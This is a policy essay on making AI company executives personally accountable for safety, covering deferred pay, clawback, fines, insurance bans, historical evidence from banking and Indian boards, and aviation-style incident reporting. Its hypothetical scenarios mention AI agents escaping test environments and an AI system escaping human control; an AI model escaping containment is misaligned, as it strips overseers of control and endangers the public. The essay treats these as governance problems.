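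A model by the economists Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp helps to explain when deferring pay is worthwhile. Guerdon Associates' *Remuneration deferral requirements not the most effective tool* (2021) summarises the model's conclusion as a mixed effect on risk-taking. In the model, moderate deferral reliably makes a manager more careful only if she has good offers elsewhere. Her employer then has to raise her total pay to keep her, which gives her more to lose. Very long deferral backfires because it makes care so expensive to reward that the employer settles for less of it. Senior people at AI developers have excellent offers elsewhere, so moderate deferral might work better for them than for most bankers.

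There is much less evidence on clawback alone. In a 2015 study of American companies that adopted clawback voluntarily, Chan and colleagues found that managers relied less on accounting judgements and more on real business decisions to raise reported profits, the same shift that followed Sarbanes-Oxley.

### How AI developers pay their people

Anthropic's executive pay is the easiest to examine, because the company filed to list its shares on Nasdaq on 26 October 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, received $17.96 million in 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options*. Of this, $654,167 was salary, and most of the rest was shares and options. The shares vest quarterly on the conditions that he stays at the company and that the listing takes effect (Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*), and neither condition depends on safety.

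Once listed, Anthropic will need the clawback policy that Nasdaq requires, but the policy would probably not cover these awards because the American rule excludes pay that vests based on continued employment or on events unrelated to the company's financial results.

Some contract terms even work against malus. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to speed up the vesting of its top executives' time-based equity if they left in certain circumstances. For its finance chief, Krishna Rao, these include dismissal without cause. In many contracts "cause" means something close to deliberate wrongdoing, so an executive dismissed for carelessness could leave with more shares than if she had stayed and the board had applied malus.

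The bigger difficulty is that founders' annual pay hardly matters to them. Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut* reports that Amodei owns about 240.6 million shares. It puts co-founder Tom Brown's slightly larger stake at nearly $24 billion if the company is worth $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, cancelling all of Amodei's 2025 pay would cost him less than a thousandth of the value of his stake.

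Other founders have even less pay to lose. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei made $18 million in 2025* reports that Elon Musk received $54,080 that year as chief executive of SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI. Sam Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, and his salary that year was about $76,000. Pay rules cannot affect a chief executive who has neither a bonus nor shares, so an authority would have to rely on fines and bans.

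Ordinary staff are somewhere in between. Employees of a private company cannot easily sell their shares, so developers arrange sales for them. Anthropic completed one in April 2026, in which selected shareholders, including staff, sold about $4.66 billion of shares, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Each sale makes that wealth harder to take back, because a company can cancel shares much more easily than it can recover cash.

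Some Anthropic staff and executives will be able to sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading after the company lists, and a further 35% after it publishes its 2026 results. This kind of restriction is weaker than deferral because, although holders lose money if the share price falls, they keep their shares even if they caused the fall.

A developer could put a founder's wealth at risk by asking him to place some of his existing shares with an independent trustee while he is a named manager and for some years afterwards. At the $1.5 trillion valuation, 1% of Amodei's shares would be worth more than $230 million, about 13 times his 2025 pay. The shares would have to come from the part he means to keep, because Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropy and cancelling those shares would mostly punish charities.

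Somebody also has to be willing to cut executives' pay. Anthropic's founders plan to control 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders, including the election of some directors. Directors may hesitate to cut the pay of people who can vote them out, so it would be safer to leave the decision to the directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints. A law could also require the cuts, as Australia's does for deferred bonuses.

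Microsoft is the best-known example of a company tying pay to security. In April 2024 a US government review board criticised its security culture, after hackers linked to China had broken into the email accounts of senior American officials. Microsoft then made security count for a third of the individual-performance part of its top executives' annual bonuses. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board to reduce his own bonus for that year, and received $5.2 million in cash instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay still rose to $79.1 million, because most of it was in shares. The reduction was a serious gesture but a weak incentive, since it came to about 7% of his total pay.

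The safety lead's pay needs a different structure. Under UK guidance, bonuses should make up a smaller share of pay for bank staff who monitor risk than for the people they monitor. At an AI developer, the safety lead usually holds the same shares as everyone else, and a delayed launch may reduce their value. A higher salary and fewer shares would reduce the money she could lose by objecting.

### What should trigger a cut

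Larkmoor could tie its chief technology officer's deferred pay to several things, and an executive could find a way around each of them.

| Trigger | Example | Advantage | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outcome | A model causes more than $10 million of damage | Hard to argue with once proved | Blame the customer; settle quietly with the victim; hope that the harm surfaces after vesting |
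| Breach of the safety framework | Staff use a model before the required tests | Punishes carelessness before anyone is hurt | Write vague promises, or amend them in time |
| Late incident report | The authority hears after ten days instead of three | Easy to check against a timeline | Avoid finding out; classify the incident as minor |
| Missed safety target | More than five containment faults in a year | Rewards steady improvement | Stop looking for faults; don't record them |

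Missed targets are the worst of these triggers. In 2010 an explosion on Transocean's drilling rig, the Deepwater Horizon, killed 11 people. Transocean told its shareholders that it had had its best year for safety by its statistical measures, and it paid its executives part of their safety bonuses. They gave the money away after a public outcry. The company's formula counted incidents and their potential severity across the whole fleet, so a good record elsewhere could outweigh a catastrophe. An AI developer that based pay on its count of containment faults could make the same mistake, and would also give its engineers a financial reason not to find any.

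A harmful outcome is a fairer trigger for cutting pay, but it depends heavily on luck. Two managers may make the same careless decision, and only one decision may lead to a disaster. Breaches of the framework and late reports are better tests of a manager's conduct, provided the framework's commitments are specific enough to make a breach clear.

All four triggers give her a reason to hide incidents. If an escape costs the chief technology officer $7.2 million whether she reports it or someone else discovers it, she can only gain by keeping quiet. The size of the cut should therefore depend mainly on what she did after she found out. Applied to the $20 million award, after two parts have vested, the rule might look like this:

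| What she did | What she loses |
|---|---|
| Took reasonable steps beforehand and reported within 72 hours | Nothing |
| Was careless beforehand but reported within 72 hours | The next deferred part, $2.4 million |
| Reported late without a good reason | Everything unvested, $7.2 million |
| Concealed it | The whole award, $20 million |

The 72 hours should run from when she knew or should have known, so that she gains nothing by avoiding the news.

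American aviation has used a similar bargain since the 1970s. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a confidential programme run by NASA can generally avoid a fine or suspension, unless the case involves an accident or a crime. The programme has collected a very large number of reports on mistakes that regulators would otherwise not have heard about.

A careless manager who reports an escape promptly still loses $2.4 million under the rule above, and the authority can still ban her, so prompt reporting would not excuse her entirely. Larkmoor could also withdraw the lower rate if the same fault happened again. Some leniency is worth accepting because a reported escape lets other developers check their own test environments.

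The rule should apply only to named managers. If engineers also lost pay when a model escaped, they would have a reason to hide the escape from the chief technology officer, who could then truthfully say she had not known. Larkmoor would do better to pay a bonus to the engineer who reports the fault.

Putting pay at risk can also silence people. In May 2024 *Vox* reported that OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel the vested equity of departing staff who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Altman apologised, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and promised to change the documents. A malus or clawback clause at an AI developer should therefore list all its triggers and explicitly exclude criticising the company or talking to a regulator or outside evaluator about safety.

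## What personal sanctions can and cannot deter

Besides losing pay, a named manager could face a fine, a ban or even prison. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker set out what is still the standard way to predict whether such threats work. In his model, a person breaks a rule if what she would gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it.

### The price of a skipped test

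Suppose Larkmoor's chief executive owns $500 million of its shares. If she skips a safety test, the company can release its model before a rival does, and her shares will gain $50 million. Skipping the test also raises the chance of a catastrophe, in which she would lose everything, by 1 in 1,000.

Skipping the test raises her expected loss by $500 million × 0.001, or $0.5 million. That is 1% of the $50 million she gains, so she skips it. The prospect of ruin would stop her only if skipping the test raised the chance of a catastrophe by at least 10 percentage points.

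Now suppose the law punishes her for skipping the test, whatever happens afterwards. The authority has a 20% chance of catching her, and she would then forfeit 60% of her $500 million in equity. The expected cost of skipping the test is $60 million, so she runs it.

The share of her equity she must stand to lose depends on how likely the authority is to catch her and prove its case:

| Chance of a sanction | Share of her equity that cancels out the $50 million gain |
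|---|---|
| 5% | 200%, which is impossible |
| 10% | 100% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 80% | 12.5% |

A fine based on annual income, like Carlos Abarca's £81,620, would not deter her even if the authority were certain to catch her.

In this model, doubling the chance of a sanction deters as much as doubling its size. In practice the chance probably matters more. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research in 2013 and concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters crime better than the severity of the punishment. Most of that research concerns street crime, but it is a reason to doubt that long sentences, such as the 20-year maximum in the Sanders–Casar bill, will achieve much alone. The bill would also let a new federal department inspect powerful models before release, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. These inspections may deter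 executives more than the length of the sentence.

The example simplifies by treating the chief executive as indifferent between losing $60 million for certain and a 20% chance of losing $300 million. Most people would fear the gamble more, so a smaller penalty might deter her, although the founder of an AI company may be unusually comfortable with risk. The example also assumes that she still owns the shares when the authority catches her, and it ignores her conscience. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so she would act on her own guesses, which could easily be too low.

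### Harm that nobody can punish afterwards

A catastrophe could cost other people far more than it costs the senior manager. Suppose it killed 100,000 people. If each life is worth $10 million, roughly the value US agencies use when they weigh safety rules, the deaths alone amount to $1 trillion. A 1 in 1,000 chance of that has an expected cost of $1 billion, about 2,000 times her own expected loss. A larger fine would not close the gap, because she can't pay more than she has.

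Companies have the same limit, and judges sometimes restrict their liability for enormous losses even further because they think full liability would be unfair, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*.

After a large enough disaster, a personal sanction may add nothing. The chief executive's shares would probably already be worthless, so the authority would have nothing to confiscate. Prison would remain a threat only if the courts still worked and she was alive to stand trial. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, there might be no authority left to punish anyone.

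Even a very large penalty cannot deter someone who is sure that her model is safe. Van der Merwe and his co-authors warn that liability may favour the companies that judge their own models safest, even if that judgment is irrational. Suppose five developers could each release a similar model with a true risk of catastrophe of 2%, and they estimate that risk at 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 4%. If liability leads each of them to hold back at any estimate above 0.75%, only the developer that underestimated the risk most will release its model.

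Competition also weakens the threat of personal sanctions. If a chief executive expects a rival to release an equally dangerous model next month, holding back will not save her from a catastrophe. She may also believe that her own company would handle the technology more carefully. Rules that bind both companies would help, but they might not cover a rival in another country.

These limits are good reasons not to rely on punishment for the worst risks. A government can instead stop the dangerous act. Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, it could block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. Such a block works whatever the chief executive believes. However, the government has to know about the danger in time, and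 someone inside the company will usually know first.

### Insurance and indemnities

A penalty deters less if somebody else pays it. Most large American companies buy insurance for their directors and officers, and many also promise to indemnify (reimburse) them. If an insurer covered half the chief executive's forfeiture, her expected cost would fall from $60 million to $30 million, and skipping the test would be profitable again.

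Widespread insurance often weakens the effect of directors' personal liability in the United States, according to *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors?* (Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen, 2021). The paper studies India, which bans companies from indemnifying independent directors for corporate malfeasance.

The UK financial rules are a good model for AI. A firm may not pay an employee's FCA fine or arrange insurance to cover it, though insurance can cover the cost of defending a case. That distinction is sensible because investigations last for years and many end without any finding against the manager. A manager who could not afford a lawyer might settle a case she should have won.

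An AI regime would need to ban companies from compensating executives for lost shares as well as from paying their fines, since the most useful penalties for founders would take shares. If the ban covered only fines, Larkmoor's board could obey it and then give the chief executive a generous new award the following year. The authority should be able to see executives' pay for several years after a sanction and treat any award that makes up for the sanction as a breach by the company.

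A similar problem exists between companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) criticizes developers for using contracts to shift responsibility to smaller firms that can hardly test the model. The Institute's bill would void any contract that forces others to indemnify a frontier developer.

Insurance can sometimes improve safety. Van der Merwe and his co-authors note that insurers can charge careless companies more, and that a premium due this year may influence a company more reliably than a lawsuit that may never come. They also report doubts about how well insurers monitor their customers and whether anyone can insure against an unprecedented catastrophe. In any case, this argument supports insuring a company's liability to victims, not an executive's personal penalty.

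### Why sanctions may still work

The authority can penalize executives for conduct, such as skipping tests, ignoring faults and filing late reports, instead of for catastrophes. Developers do these things far more often than they cause disasters, so the authority gets many more chances to act, and courts and regulators will still exist to impose the penalty. The deterrent also does not depend on the executive's opinion of the danger, because a chief executive who is certain that her model is harmless can still see that she might lose $300 million for skipping a test.

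Near misses are useful for the same reason. If an agent escapes a test environment and a firewall happens to stop it, the authority can examine the manager's decisions as thoroughly as if the agent had shut down a hospital.

Conduct has to be described before it can be punished. Tsetis, the supplement founder who wants AI executives to face personal liability, argues that a checklist tells a company what to test, while "personal exposure makes you worry about what isn't on the list". He is right that a penalty for skipping listed tests gives nobody a reason to look for dangers that the list leaves out. Liability for a catastrophe should in theory supply that reason, but judging by the arithmetic, it would probably be a weak one for a rare disaster. A general duty to take reasonable steps is probably the best compromise, because it covers unlisted risks and the authority can enforce it before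 anyone is hurt.

Clear ownership may also work without much punishment. In Becker's model, the executive knows about the danger and decides to accept it, but Larkmoor's chief technology officer gained nothing from the payroll break-in. She read "network issues" and moved on. If everyone had known that she was responsible for containment, the engineer might have called her directly, and she might have taken the phrase more seriously. This fits the UK experience, where firms reported clearer responsibilities even though regulators rarely punished anyone.

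Executives also care about their careers. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) followed 2,206 people whom American authorities had held responsible for misleading financial reports, and 93% had lost their jobs by the end of the enforcement action. Dismissal may be a bigger threat than the fine to an ordinary executive. It is a smaller threat to a founder who controls the board, which is a reason to give an AI authority the power to ban people itself.

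### Bankers who stood to lose their own money

Marriage law provides the best historical test of personal liability. When a woman married in early nineteenth-century America, her husband generally took control of her money and other movable property, so his creditors could seize it. States later passed laws that kept a wife's property separate. A banker who married after such a law therefore had less to lose if his bank failed than a colleague who had married before it.

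*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when some managers had less personal liability because they had married after a change in marital property law. Banks run by these managers borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878.

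Wedding dates are useful for studying the effect of liability because couples probably didn't choose them with bank regulation in mind. Managers who married later were often younger, and younger managers may take more risks anyway. But the effects were strongest among the bankers whose liability had fallen the most, as one would expect if liability was the cause.

Before 1933, many American states imposed double liability on bank shareholders. If the bank failed, they lost their investment and could also have to pay its creditors up to the face value of their shares. Other states imposed no such penalty. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate et al., 2021) compares state-regulated banks of similar size with and without double liability during the Great Depression. The rate of distress was 29% higher at banks without it. For example, if 20 in every 100 banks with double liability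 got into trouble, about 26 in every 100 without it did.

The study is about shareholders, but bank managers at the time typically held large stakes. Aldunate and his colleagues therefore suspect that double liability worked mainly by giving managers and directors more to lose. They conclude that making key decision-makers bear more of the losses would probably make banks safer today. This is a reasonable conjecture, but their comparison cannot separate the managers' behaviour from everyone else's.

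*Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline*, a 2018 working paper published by the US Office of Financial Research, however, found that double liability for shareholders did not reduce banks' risk before the Great Depression, but did make depositors less likely to run. In a 2018 post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, the same researchers explain that depositors who expect shareholders to cover their losses have less reason to watch the bank. They warn that modern clawback rules could have a similar side effect on creditors.

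The two sets of findings may be compatible. Aldunate and his colleagues also found no difference in borrowing or cash holdings just before the Depression. Banks with double liability may have survived more often partly because their depositors stayed calm, not only because their managers were careful. That would weaken the case for applying the result to AI developers, which have no depositors. The New England study is better evidence here because it found differences in the managers' own behavior.

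This evidence supports the general claim that people take fewer risks when their own money is at stake, but it transfers only partly to AI. The bankers owed money automatically when the bank failed, and no regulator had to show that they had been careless. Bank failures were also common enough for bankers to fear one in their own careers. An AI executive would face a less certain penalty for a much rarer event. The closest equivalent would be automatic forfeiture after a defined near miss, which would be harsher than the UK's reasonable steps test.

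A government that has a list of named managers may feel reassured and send fewer inspectors. Fewer inspections would make sanctions less likely, which would weaken the threat that seemed to justify the cut.

### Who leaves when liability arrives

India offers the clearest evidence on whether liability drives good people away. Until 2013, its company law did not make independent directors personally liable for a company's offences. A new Companies Act then made them liable for wrongdoing they knew about and consented to, or that happened because they had not been diligent. Courts have since frozen some directors' personal assets.

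Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen studied companies listed on India's National Stock Exchange from 2009 to 2016. The share of independent directors leaving each year rose from 10.2% to 13.9%, which is roughly one extra departure every three years on a board with ten independent directors. Departures did not rise significantly among inside directors, whom the change did not affect.

Directors with expert knowledge were more likely to leave. The companies' value fell by 1.16%, judging by share price reactions when directors were replaced. But directors with poor attendance also left, and those who stayed attended more meetings. The researchers checked India's other corporate governance reforms from the same period and concluded that they did not explain the departures.

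*Deterrence for Independent Directors and Corporate Boards* (Chakrabarti and Subramanian, 2012) found that independent directors also left boards in large numbers after the 2009 accounting scandal at the Indian company Satyam, and that the quality of those who remained fell. Directors left because they thought their risk of liability had risen, although no new law had made them liable.

Reducing liability also has costs. Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen cite research finding that after Nevada cut the personal liability of officers and directors in 2001, companies there lost value and had to correct their accounts more often.

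The Indian results probably overstate how many AI executives would leave. India caps what independent directors can earn, and departures rose more among those with little financial reason to stay. Larkmoor's chief executive, by contrast, would give up a job that might earn her hundreds of millions of dollars if she left.

The independent director in charge of staff concerns and the safety lead on a fixed salary, who both check the chief executive, are much more like the Indian directors, with modest rewards and a reputation to protect. A law that exposed them to the same penalties as the chief executive could drive away the people the regime most depends on. This is another reason to limit their liability to dishonesty and plain neglect.

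### Paperwork and silence

Fear of blame can lead people to do unnecessary work to protect themselves. In a 2005 study, David Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialities that attract many lawsuits, and 93% reported practising defensive medicine, such as ordering tests that their patients did not need. The figure may be too high because the doctors were describing their own behaviour during a crisis over insurance costs. But an AI manager has the same temptation to commission a test because it will look good in her file. Such tests take computing power and staff time away from tests that might find a problem.

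The threat of liability can lead companies to avoid putting doubts in writing. Van der Merwe and his co-authors suggest that legislators could require companies to investigate and document risks, or make doing so count as evidence that the company was careful.

Silence about near misses is dangerous. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake in the same place and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines' pilots.

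NASA's confidential reporting programme for pilots came out of this accident. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran it at first, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes details that could identify the people involved before it shares the reports.

Denmark went further in 2001, when parliament made air traffic controllers' error reports confidential and protected controllers from punishment for what they reported, while making it an offence not to report. Controllers had been reluctant to report errors because they could face punishment and journalists could obtain the reports. In the following year, reports of aircraft getting too close to each other rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50, according to Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company. Flying in Denmark is very unlikely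 to have become three times as dangerous in a year, so most of the increase was probably incidents that controllers would previously not have reported.

### Protecting reports while punishing concealment

The Danish law is a good starting point for AI because it both protects people who report and punishes those who hide things. A manager who expects to escape notice can still keep quiet if the law only protects reports. But if it only punishes concealment, people who report their own mistakes are admitting fault without any protection.

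The American system also has limits that an AI authority could copy. Besides the exceptions for deliberate breaches, accidents and crimes, a pilot loses protection if the FAA has found another violation in the previous five years. The FAA may not use the report to punish the pilot, but it can still investigate an incident that it learns about from another source. An AI authority could likewise promise not to use an engineer's report against her, and still examine the logs and act against the manager who ignored her.

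Punishing engineers for honest mistakes would make it harder to deter Larkmoor's chief executive, because the authority will usually depend on staff to find out what happened. Suppose 30 employees know that she skipped the test, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is about 79% (1 − 0.95^30). If fear of punishment cuts each person's chance to 1%, the total falls to about 26%. Colleagues influence one another, so the real figures would differ, but fear would still make a report less likely. If the authority could prove its case whenever someone reported, deterring the chief executive would require a penalty of about 13% of her equity in the first case and about 38% in the second.

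The named manager also needs a reason to report her own failures. If admitting carelessness would cost her $10 million and she has a 20% chance of being found out, the penalty for being caught hiding it has to exceed $50 million. The penalty for the original failure should therefore be well below the maximum. If a chief executive had already lost all her equity for skipping a test, she would have nothing more to lose by deleting the evidence. If she had lost only 60%, the authority could take the other 40% for lying about it.

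Aviation's practice of publishing incident reports without names would be hard to copy for frontier AI. Thousands of flights take off every day, so an unnamed report could come from almost any of them. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a report that several hundred agents had joined an attack would immediately identify the developer. The receiving body could delay publication, or send other developers a description of the fault without the details of the incident. But if a fault put other companies in immediate danger, the body would have to warn them even if the warning revealed the source. The law should therefore protect reporters even when everyone can guess who they are.
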